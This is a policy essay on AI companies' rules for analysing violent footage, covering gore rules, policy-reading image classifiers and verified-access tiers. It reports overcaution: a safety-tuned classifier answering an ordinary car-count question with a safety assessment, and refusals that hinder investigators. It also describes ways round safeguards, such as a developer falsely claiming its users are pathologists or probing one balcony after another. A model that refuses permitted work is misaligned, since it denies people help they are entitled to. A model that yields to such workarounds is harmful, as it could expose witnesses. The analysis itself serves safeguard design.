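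It is unclear whether the model should fulfill some requests, such as a researcher's request for 200 realistic pictures of massacre victims to train a detector of fake atrocity photographs. The scientific context suggests that it should, but the "good cause" sentence suggests that it shouldn't. OpenAI's two examples under the gore rule don't settle this case because both are about sex. The ambiguity matters much less for analysis, because the pathologist's request fits both the medical context and the rule on user-supplied material.

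The best argument for allowing everyone to analyse footage is that it helps people whom an identity check would miss. The shopkeeper who filmed the market video has no press card, and neither does a woman searching it for her brother. The policy also gives nobody a reason to pretend to be a journalist, and it suits a model's limited knowledge of its users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The 2025 rules tell models not to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions.

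Users may not get a description even when the rules permit one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and other safety layers can interrupt a permitted conversation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. If the system measured fixation mainly by how often violence came up, it would flag an investigator who spent a week on one massacre.

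OpenAI is also limiting ChatGPT's reconstructions of past mass attacks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). Reporters and investigators reconstruct attacks to establish who fired and when. The limits could affect them too, depending on how OpenAI distinguishes their requests from those of someone who admires the attacker.

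### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

The basic structure appears to be the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that the company's "red line" commitments had not changed and that the ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. The approach to gore and user-supplied material has therefore probably survived, but this is an inference from the structure. The wording quoted above is from 2025, and a developer should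 check it against the current edition before relying on it.

Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, models should follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could lead a model to suggest blurring a witness's face in disturbing footage before publication. But professional norms conflict. An editor may want the face blurred while an investigator needs an unaltered copy, so the model would have to work out which job the user was doing.

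The new edition also has guidance on using information from earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Similarly, if an investigator mentions a witness's name in one chat, the model should leave it out of a public caption it writes in another.

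Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI explains what its strictest rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. He considers this a change for the worse. For the man who names the military unit in the market video, protecting his identity also prevents physical harm, because someone who learns who he is could try to kill him.

### When analysis adds more than a little risk

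OpenAI's argument about added risk depends on what the answer lets the user do that the file alone does not. The table applies this test to five requests.

| Request | What the answer adds | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the visible injuries | Words for what the user can see | Few people, if the description stays private |
| Translate what a witness says | The meaning, if the user doesn't know the language | The witness |
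| Name a bystander from their face | A name that isn't in the file | The bystander |
| Find where the camera stood | A location that may not be obvious | The person filming |
| Sort thousands of hours of video | Months of saved work | Anyone in the footage |

The argument is strongest for descriptions of injuries. It also holds for many translations, since ordinary translation software could produce them. A soldier from the unit who speaks the witness's language can understand the recording without a translation.

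AI companies can't safely name bystanders for users they haven't checked, because the user has only a face and the model would add the identity that a perpetrator lacks. The 2025 Model Spec addresses this with a separate privacy rule, which requires models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available somewhere online. Applying the rule to everyone would hinder investigators fairly little, because the Berkeley Protocol already requires a forensic expert to identify people by face.

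The privacy rule helps less when the information is already in the upload. In an example from OpenAI, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should comply. By the same reasoning, it could list every name spoken in the market video, including that of a witness whose friend calls out to them by name.

Geolocation, which means working out where someone took a picture or video, is harder to restrict. Reporters and investigators need it to show that footage comes from the place its uploader claims. But finding the exact camera position also locates the person who was filming, which may reveal little if they were on a crowded street but gives away their address if they were on their own balcony.

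A company could let its model confirm the town or the market but not search for a particular flat. It could also require the user to suggest a location and let the model check only whether the footage matches it. Both rules would still allow much verification work, though a determined user could suggest one balcony after another until the model confirmed a match.

Sorting footage at scale creates a different problem, because each file may be harmless to analyse on its own. Human Rights Watch used AI to examine 4,400 hours of police video from Rio, which would take one person 550 working days to watch at eight hours a day. The same capability would help a security service search protest videos for everyone who shouted a slogan. A government that assigned 100 officers could watch 4,400 hours in about six days without AI, so small teams gain the most from it, whether they are rights groups or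 militias.

OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance, but a model that receives one clip at a time lacks the context of the whole project. OpenAI says it may watch for unusual activity, and monitoring an account over weeks could reveal how much footage it uploads. But the volume wouldn't reveal the purpose, because a rights group and a secret police force could both upload thousands of hours of footage of frightened people. A universal limit on volume would block both, so large collections are a stronger reason for identity checks than single videos of bodies.

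### Letting developers set the context

A developer usually knows more about its users than an AI company does. For example, a forensic institute that builds its own tool can restrict it to staff accounts and tell the model that the pictures show post-mortem examinations. Its pathologists then don't have to explain their job with every question.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, models follow a developer's instructions unless these conflict with OpenAI's higher-level rules, which include the gore rule. The institute therefore couldn't tell the model to ignore that rule. But the rule already allows graphic material in medical contexts, and the institute's instructions could establish that context, though they couldn't permit pathologists to generate gore for fun.

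Like AP when it serves other newsrooms, the AI company has an identifiable customer that supervises its own staff. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, add that the company's rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, so a doctor who uses the institute's tool must still follow the medical rules on consent and confidentiality.

Developers can also choose what happens when a filter detects violence. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score as well as a flag, so a newsroom could blur high-scoring frames until an editor clicks on them. A teaching app for children could use the same scores to block the images.

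Other companies' filters allow different adjustments. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers that developers can build into their products.

| Filter | Fixed categories | What a developer can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, from Meta | 14 | Exempt a whole category |
| ShieldGemma, from Google | 6 | Change the prompt or the cut-off score |
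| LlavaGuard, from academic researchers | 9 | Exempt a category or adjust the rules within it |

Exempting the violence category would suit a pathologist working only with wound photographs, but it would be too crude for a newsroom, which might want to allow aftermath footage and block an attacker's own film. Raising the cut-off has a similar weakness, because the attacker's film may contain less blood than the aftermath footage.

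These adjustments affect a separate classifier, and the main model can still refuse. Developers may find some models' refusals harder to predict than others'. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A developer can compare a request with a published rule, but has to test a model to learn how it exercises judgement. Judgement may be better for cases that no rule anticipated, such as a request from a witness who gives no context.

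The main weakness of this option is that a developer can lie. Someone who enjoys gore could open an API account and write that all users of the product are forensic pathologists.

From 20 November 2026, developers need OpenAI's approval to offer services that give other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval for that reason alone. A press association that offered its members direct access would therefore need approval, while a newsroom that built footage description into its editing software probably wouldn't. The rule helps control who passes on access, but it wouldn't verify the newsroom's description of its users.

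Honest developers can also make mistakes. A hospital might give all its staff access to a tool meant for three pathologists, or a newsroom might forget to close a former employee's account. The AI company would still receive the same description of the users, which would no longer be accurate.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Newsrooms, archives and hospitals need different rules for the same picture. A classifier with fixed categories can't easily apply them, because adding a new distinction usually means retraining it. Piao and colleagues tried to solve this with SafeGuard-VL, a model that is given an image and a written policy and checks whether the policy allows the image.

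An archive could, for example, write a policy for public thumbnails that allowed damaged buildings but not recognisable dead people, and a staff policy that allowed both. If it changed its rules on greyscale pictures or faces seen from a distance, it would edit a paragraph. Outsiders could also read the policy and dispute its rules, which they can't do with a score from an unexplained filter.

The researchers built SafeGuard-VL by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, in two stages. In the first, they taught it to describe harmful images, using about 100,000 pictures from the internet. The original model's captions tended to be vague, so a second, more permissive model added the missing details, changing as little else as possible. They then trained SafeGuard-VL on the revised captions.

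That stage could be useful even without a filter. An archivist needs a caption that mentions the body in the road, because leaving it out makes the catalogue less accurate. The second model could introduce errors, though, if it added violence that wasn't in the picture to the rewritten captions.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. They gave it images, each paired with a policy, had it produce several answers to each pair, and rewarded the answers whose verdict matched the correct label. The aim was to teach the model to apply the policy it was given instead of memorising one idea of what is unsafe.

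To test this, Piao and colleagues made SafeEditBench, a set of about 60 image pairs. Each pair contains an unsafe picture and an edited version without the harmful element. In one edit, a weapon became a camera. People then labelled every picture under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a kiss.

The table compares the original model with the SafeGuard-VL version that did best on this test. Scores for the most permissive policy are the percentage of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful images a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. All scores are out of 100.

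| Policy | Original model | Best SafeGuard-VL version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, allows everything | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| 2, allows sexually suggestive pictures but not extreme violence | 20.6 | 23.1 |
| 3, close to common social norms | 37.4 | 35.9 |
| 4, close to common social norms but stricter | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| 5, strictest | 70.3 | 66.2 |
| Overall, as the paper reports it | 48.7 | 49.4 |

The improvement is less than one point, which on such a small test could easily be chance. The best version did worse than the original model on two of the five policies. It also got almost half the pictures wrong under the policy that allowed everything, where the correct answer was always "safe". A pathology department that wrote "allow all injuries" couldn't rely on a classifier like this to apply that rule.

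The version in the table went through only the reinforcement-learning stage, with edited images added to its training data. The paper's main results do not include a five-policy score for the complete two-stage model. On UnsafeBench, a larger test of harmful images, that model scored 72.2, compared with 41.7 for the original. But the researchers used one policy throughout that test, so the result is little evidence of how well the model adapts to a new one. In the violence category, the score rose only from 69.1 to 70.5.

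Another experiment shows why the task is difficult. When the researchers trained a model on the most permissive policy by giving it the correct answers, it learned to call every picture safe and scored zero on the other four policies. A model trained with reinforcement learning avoided this problem but scored only 50 on the policy it was trained on, so it had hardly learned that policy either.

A better classifier still could not check a user's story. SafeGuard-VL receives only a picture and a policy. In one example, the policy allowed historical displays of guns, and the model correctly accepted a revolver because the picture showed a museum-like setting. A close-up of a wound does not show whether a pathologist or a gore collector uploaded it.

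A developer could add "the user is a war-crimes investigator" to the policy text, but the classifier could not verify it. Written policies are therefore better suited to visible conditions, such as whether a face is recognisable or a body fills the frame. People have to check whether a dead man's family has consented and whether a witness is in danger.

### Running models on the organisation's own computers

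An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't have to persuade an AI company that its purpose is legitimate. It can also avoid sending the market video to a company, which might lose the footage, hand it to a government or close the organisation's account.

On 4 August 2026, Data Cívica, Kilómetro Cero, Innocence & Justice Louisiana, Invisible Institute and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) launched a cooperative to make this easier. HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) explains that it will provide shared backups and local AI systems. The five groups work on abuses that include state violence and wrongful convictions. At first the cooperative will serve only them.

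The founders worry about losing access as well as surveillance. HRDAG cites reports that Microsoft revoked the account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. An investigator whose email, files and AI tools all came from one company could lose them on the same day.

The cooperative plans to store copies in several jurisdictions, including Canada, Mexico, the United States, Puerto Rico and Europe, so that no single one can control the data. This should protect evidence well against a seized server or a closed account. It does less to keep evidence secret, because each extra copy is another that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Encryption would help if the keys were held elsewhere. Puerto Rico adds little protection against the US government, since federal law applies there.

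Local models also make it easier to reproduce results used as evidence. The cooperative wants its partners to test whether models are accurate and reproducible on equipment it owns. An investigator could keep the exact version of the model that translated a witness's words and run it again before a trial. With a hosted service, the company might have replaced the model by then.

HRDAG's announcement doesn't give the cost. The cooperative has to pay for computers and for people who can administer them, secure them and evaluate the models. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supports the cooperative, and sharing equipment should cost each group less than working alone. But the groups will still need money for repairs and staff after any one grant ends. A small organisation with a badly maintained server might be less secure than if it relied on a large company.

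Running a model locally also doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. The organisation could train it further, but that can damage other abilities. Piao and colleagues tested QwenGuard-7B, which other researchers had trained specifically to judge whether images are safe. It averaged 36 on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it wrote a safety assessment instead of answering. An organisation that trained a model to discuss wounds would need to check that it had kept its other abilities, such as reading street signs.

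The strongest objection to this option is that nobody outside the organisation can see misuse. A company hosting the model can detect an account trying to identify hundreds of protesters and suspend it. When the model runs on a private server, the organisation has to catch this itself. The law on child sexual abuse material still applies, but no outside company can detect an upload and report it.

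Rights groups can't solve that problem for everyone, because a militia can download the same open-weight model and won't let outsiders inspect how it's used. But they can deal with misuse by their own staff. A cooperative is well placed to do this because its members could check each other's access logs without sending footage to an AI company. They could also require a second member's approval before anyone searches a collection for a particular face. Reviewers would need to see who ran each search and why, but they wouldn't need to hear the witness's voice.

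## How would a verified-use tier work?

A verified-use tier would reserve the riskiest kinds of analysis for users the AI company had checked. Anyone could still ask about a wound in the market video, but only approved users could ask which balcony someone filmed from, or search thousands of hours of video for one man's voice.

AI companies already run tiers like this for cybersecurity, which has a similar problem. A security engineer and a thief may both ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in a website, and the request may not show who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore check some users and relax their cyber filters for those who pass.

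Neither company's scheme covers violent footage. No other AI company seems to have a public scheme that does, although one could have a private arrangement with a news agency or a police force. According to Anthropic's guide to its scheme, *Cyber Verification Program*, approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a newspaper's picture desk would gain nothing if its security team were approved.

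### How OpenAI and Anthropic choose users

OpenAI widens permissions one kind of task at a time. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit of a published flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 declines, while the version for approved users writes the code. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, that version declines too, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, runs it.

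OpenAI has since introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Blue covers defensive work, and Red also covers authorised attacks. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* says Red lets members "go on offense".

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, sign in with a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI also considers what they intend to do, so completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations go through a business check by Persona, a verification company, and then a review by OpenAI.

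In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for eleven outside partners, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations. Others spent the next two months lobbying to join, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more organisations.

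A partner list is a quick way to start when the main candidates are obvious, as the makers of the major operating systems are. It would suit violent footage less well, because a company could easily think of AP and the BBC but might never have heard of a four-person archive that holds the only copies of videos from one town.

On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme to applicants and said it would move Glasswing's members into the highest of three tiers.

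| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

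Applicants for the middle tier can prove their eligibility in several ways. A testing firm may show an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one can supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

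Anthropic and OpenAI both continue to supervise users after approval. By default, they allow approved users to do only their own organisation's work, and in most organisations, administrators have to turn on the wider permissions for particular people or projects. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organisations to name one person to run the first task and another to review it.

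Neither company's guide reports how many applicants the company has refused or how many approved users have misused their access. The two schemes are therefore useful as designs, but they don't show how well vetting works.

### When a public body decides

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator chooses who gets access. Researchers apply for unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or threats to freedom of expression. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.

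Researchers must also need the restricted data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the platforms, tells them in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

The regulator also decides how an approved researcher will see the data. It can tell the company to send a copy, or have the researcher analyse the data on a secure system without receiving one. It then publishes a summary of each request it makes to a company. This process is more open than the cybersecurity schemes, in which the company that sells the service also judges the applicants.

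The EU's system for giving vetted researchers access to data is also very slow. The regulator has 80 working days to request the data or explain why it won't, and it can extend that period. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by 16 September, according to notes on a talk given that day by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (2026). The 80 days for those 49 applications should have run out by then, unless regulators had extended or paused them. Such a wait might be acceptable to a historian but would be too long for a reporter checking an air strike from the day before.

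Article 40 now applies to one AI service, ChatGPT. The EU added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A vetted researcher might therefore ask OpenAI for records of how often ChatGPT refused questions about violent images, which would help fill the gap in evidence on over-refusal. But Article 40 would entitle the researcher only to data about the service, not to wider permissions when they upload their own footage.

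Britain's plan for testing AI models for child sexual abuse imagery also depends on the state, because testers need permission from ministers. The permission covers a particular activity, so it wouldn't let a charity's staff make or view abuse images for other reasons.

Analysing a video of an air strike generally requires no such permission, so an AI company could set up a tier for that alone. Governments could still interrupt access. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, export controls affected Claude Mythos 5, a later version of the Glasswing model, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations only after the government approved. A human-rights group outside the US should therefore plan for losing access halfway through a case.

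### What each check fails to prove

An AI company could check an applicant's identity, profession, organisation or purpose. Each of these shows something useful and leaves a different question open.

| Check | Possible evidence | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport and live selfie | That the person has a professional reason to use the footage |
| Profession | Entry in a medical register, published journalism | That this request is part of the job |
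| Organisation | Business registration, work login, editor's letter | That everyone with a login will behave properly |
| Purpose | Project description, case number, court order | That the user will do only what they described |

Checking identity mainly helps after misuse, since a passport shows almost nothing about why someone wants the footage. If a verified user passes a witness's location to a militia, the company can ban that person and give their name to investigators. Someone who signed up with a throwaway email address could be back within minutes of a ban.

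A pathologist's profession is easy to check because countries that license doctors keep registers of them. A journalist's is harder to check. Many countries don't require journalists to have a licence, and a government that issues press cards may refuse them to the reporters most likely to investigate its air strikes. Anthropic's list of alternatives for small testing firms would be a better model than a single credential. A freelance reporter could show a year of published work and a reference from an editor who had commissioned some of it.

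Checking the organisation adds an employer who can discipline a user and close their account when they leave, but it doesn't establish that the employer's aims are good. Jihadology, the archive of extremist material, automatically approves government email addresses. Anthropic, by contrast, is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose its capabilities, according to an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

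Anthropic's caution would suit the market video better, but war-crimes prosecutors also work for governments, so they would face the same extra questions.

An applicant's purpose is the most relevant thing to check, but checking it relies most on the applicant's word. In cybersecurity, outsiders can verify some of what an applicant says. OpenAI wants to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A bank, for example, can prove that it owns its website and has approved an attack on it.

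A request involving footage has no equivalent of the bank, which can consent to tests of its own systems. The reporter may own the copy on her laptop, but the people filmed are the ones in danger, and most of them will never hear of the request. Her editor can authorise the investigation, but nobody can consent on behalf of the woman on the balcony. A tier for violent footage therefore needs tighter limits on tasks than a cybersecurity tier with the same identity checks.

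### From application to expiry

Suppose a six-person human-rights group has collected 3,000 videos of air strikes. It wants to find every clip of one strike on a market, work out where each camera was, and reconstruct the order of events.

The group should apply as an organisation, with a director who answers for its conduct and a list of the staff who need access. Freelancers could apply through a sponsor, such as a university or a press-freedom organisation, that knows their work and agrees to investigate complaints about them. People with no sponsor should still be able to apply, but for fewer tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly limit individuals to their lowest tier.

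The company would then open specific tasks. One reasonable division is below.

| User | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Describe injuries, transcribe and translate speech, check whether a clip fits a suggested town |
| Verified individual | Work on violent footage for weeks without automatic pauses to the account |
| Approved organisation | Find exact camera positions, search large collections, group clips that show the same unnamed person |
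| Closed in this tier | Put a name to a stranger's face, make realistic new images of violence |

The benefit in the second row would spare investigators the pauses that OpenAI plans for users who seem to fixate on violence. If the company knew who an investigator was, it could have a person review her account before suspending it.

Child sexual abuse material remains prohibited for every user, including verified ones. A verified tier could in principle let a few users identify strangers from their faces, but there is little reason to allow this because human-rights investigators already leave facial identification to forensic experts. Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent.

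The wider permissions should be off until a user turns them on for a particular case. Daybreak works much like this. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, approved users who sign in through ChatGPT have to switch Daybreak on before making a request, or the ordinary safeguards apply. A human-rights group could also require staff to enter a case number when they turn on the permissions. This wouldn't stop a dishonest employee, but a reviewer could question searches that don't seem to fit the case, such as a search for a balcony in a case about a prison.

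Logging is more awkward with footage than with computer code. To investigate misuse, the company needs to know what a user asked. But if it keeps every upload, it also keeps the voice of the man who named the military unit. It could instead log the user, time, case, task, model version and each file's hash. If someone complained, an auditor could ask the group for the file and use the hash to confirm that it matched the one uploaded.

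This protects the witness better, but a dishonest group could claim to have lost the file. The tier's rules could make such a claim grounds for suspending access. Alternatively, customers could store the full records themselves. Anthropic is preparing such an arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Access should end when the case closes, or after a year if the case is still open, with a short form to renew it. It should also end as soon as a user leaves the group. The easiest way to manage that is single sign-on, in which people log in to the AI service through their work account, so closing that account also ends their access. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red. The logs have to be kept after access ends, because a victim's family might not discover misuse until much later.

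Users need two kinds of appeal, one against a rejected application and one against a refusal after approval. At Anthropic, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI asks approved users who hit an unexpected block to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. Neither company's guide describes an external appeal.

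The company should give a written reason for each rejection and send appeals to a second reviewer who knows the profession. A reviewer who has worked in an archive will recognise a genuine cataloguing project faster than a general support agent. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. A similar body could hear appeals about footage, so that a reporter who had criticised an AI company wouldn't have to depend on its goodwill.

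### Borrowing from the professions

Several of these features have older counterparts in newsrooms, investigations, archives and hospitals. None of them transfers perfectly.

| Professional practice | Version for an AI tier | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| AP sends fuller footage to newsrooms that answer for what they publish | A named editor reviews results before anyone uses them | A person working alone has no editor |
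| Investigators record why they collected a file and who handled it | Each request carries a case number and purpose | A false purpose can look as convincing as a true one |
| Archives let people watch without downloading | Users question a model about a collection but can't copy the files | The answer may contain the dangerous fact |
| Hospitals log who opened each picture | The service logs who ran each task | The log can't follow an answer after it leaves the service |

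The lack of an editor is the most serious of these problems, because a user may be able to do harm with an answer straight away. For example, a soldier who learned which balcony the video was filmed from could use that information to do harm without publishing anything.

A company could require a second person's approval for the riskiest tasks. In the six-person group, one investigator would request a camera's exact position and a colleague would approve it before the model answered. Two dishonest colleagues could get around this, and it would delay urgent work, but it would stop a curious or angry employee from acting alone.

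Anthropic's rules for outside customers suggest a way to include people who work alone. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff run the model and review the results. The customer gets the finished report but not the model's raw answers. Anthropic approves each service separately.

An established archive could do the same for freelancers. A reporter would send the market video and explain what she needed, and the archive's staff would run the search. They might tell her that the clip came from the north side of the market and leave out the flat number. She wouldn't have to pass the AI company's checks or give it her passport. The archive would need money for the staff time, and its reviewers would have to see more disturbing footage.

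Letting users view a picture without downloading it gives an archive most of the protection it needs, because the picture itself is usually what must be protected. This helps less with AI analysis, where the user may already have the picture and the new danger is an answer short enough for anyone to memorise. Limiting the answer matters more here, for example by giving a street instead of an address.

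None of the four practices was designed for a tool that can also generate images. A hospital can log each time a doctor opens a wound photograph, but those records don't help it decide what to do when the doctor asks for 40 realistic variations of that wound, each of which could pass for evidence outside the hospital. The doctor's verified status might even make the fakes more believable.

Approval to analyse footage should therefore not include permission to generate it. A researcher who needs synthetic images to train a detector of fake atrocity images could apply separately, and the images would be kept on a closed system. The company could make a reasonable exception for blurring, which doesn't require access to its image generator. After an investigator marks the faces she wants to hide, ordinary software can blur those areas and check that every pixel outside them matches the original.

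### How strict should the check be?

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for the tier and 200 of them (2%) have harmful aims. The check wrongly admits 5% of those 200 and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 9,800. It admits 10 harmful users and 8,820 legitimate ones, and turns away 980 legitimate applicants. The table compares this result with a looser check and a stricter one.

| | Looser | Original | Stricter |
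|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful applicants admitted | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Share of legitimate applicants rejected | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful users admitted | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Legitimate users admitted | 9,604 | 8,820 | 6,860 |
| Legitimate applicants turned away | 196 | 980 | 2,940 |

Moving from the looser check to the original keeps out 30 more harmful users and turns away 784 more legitimate applicants, or about 26 for each additional harmful user kept out. Moving from the original to the stricter check keeps out only eight more harmful users and turns away another 1,960 legitimate applicants, or 245 for each.

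Whether a stricter check is worthwhile depends on what the tier lets users do. If it only spares them automatic account pauses, turning away 245 investigators to stop one gore enthusiast would not be worthwhile. The stricter check is easier to defend if the tier lets users find exactly where a witness was filming, because eight harmful users could then cause several deaths. This is a good reason to have separate levels, with a light check for low-risk tasks and a demanding one for searches and locations.

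Appeals can let in more legitimate users while admitting fewer harmful ones than a looser check would. In the original version, the company rejects 1,170 people, and 84% of them are legitimate. Suppose they all appeal, and the second reviewer accepts 80% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the harmful ones. That adds 784 legitimate users and about 10 harmful ones. The tier then has 9,604 legitimate users, the same number as under the looser check, but about 20 harmful users instead of 40.

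The calculation assumes that the second reviewer judges the appeal independently. If both reviewers rely on the same forged letter from an editor, more harmful applicants will get through on appeal than calculated.

Letting people reapply without limit would also weaken the check. If a harmful applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time and applied ten times, the chance of being approved at least once would be about 40%. The company should let people reapply, as Anthropic does, but reviewers need to see the earlier applications and what has changed since.

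A real company wouldn't know any of these rates at first, because applicants with harmful aims don't reveal them. It could estimate the share of impostors it admits by paying testers to submit false applications. To estimate how many legitimate applicants it turns away, it could ask outside journalists, pathologists and investigators to review a random sample of rejections.

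## What new risks would verified tiers create?

Even if verification kept out every impostor, a verified tier would still create risks. Approved users can have their accounts stolen, use their access to spy on an ex-partner, or work for a government that wants to find witnesses. The tier also creates a list of people who handle evidence of atrocities, and some governments would want to see it.

There is no public verified tier for violent footage to study, so the evidence comes from systems that partly resemble one. Most of it comes from police databases, because their users' professional roles are checked and the software usually logs their searches.

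### Stolen, shared and rented accounts

When police request a customer's details in an emergency, many phone and internet companies skip some of their usual checks. A government email address makes such a request look genuine, so criminals buy and sell hacked accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes a seller who claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and another criminal who charged $100 to teach the method. A hacked FBI email account costs $40, according to TechRadar's *FBI.gov email accounts are being sold online*.

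PayPal refused a forged request that cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. In another case, an alleged stalker posed as a police officer and wrote to Verizon from ProtonMail, an email service open to anyone. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave him his victim's address and phone logs, and that he then drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought the victim lived.

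A handful of outsiders in a private online chat also reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted AI model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the access affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

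David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access. Operators of a footage tier should therefore count the people who can log in as well as the organisations they have approved.

The best protection against theft is a login that criminals can't steal by tricking someone into typing a password, such as one that requires a physical security key. The FBI also recommends giving powerful accounts their extra permissions only for a set time. In a footage tier, a stolen laptop might then expose one case for an afternoon instead of all the group's cases.

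Urgent requests need particular care because criminals invent emergencies to rush reviewers. A reporter who needs a camera position tonight may have a good reason, but if the company has never dealt with her, it would be safer to send her to an approved archive that can run the search.

A security key does little to prevent misuse of an account when its owner cooperates. The National CIO Review's *Hackers Masquerading as Cops Exploit Loophole in Big Tech Data Requests* mentions an officer who allegedly considered letting hackers use his official account. In return, he would have received a share of the profits, and the hackers would have removed his details from a site that publishes private information.

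### Approved users who spy on people they know

Automated license plate readers are roadside cameras that record when and where each car passes. Police officers can search these records, often through a system run by Flock Safety. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) lists dozens of cases in which officers allegedly searched for partners, former partners or people they wanted to date. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors accuse one officer of running more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A Kentucky officer allegedly searched for his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026).

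The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over these cameras, so it has a reason to look for abuse. Many of the entries in its list are allegations. Without a count of the officers who use the system properly, the list also can't show what share misuse it.

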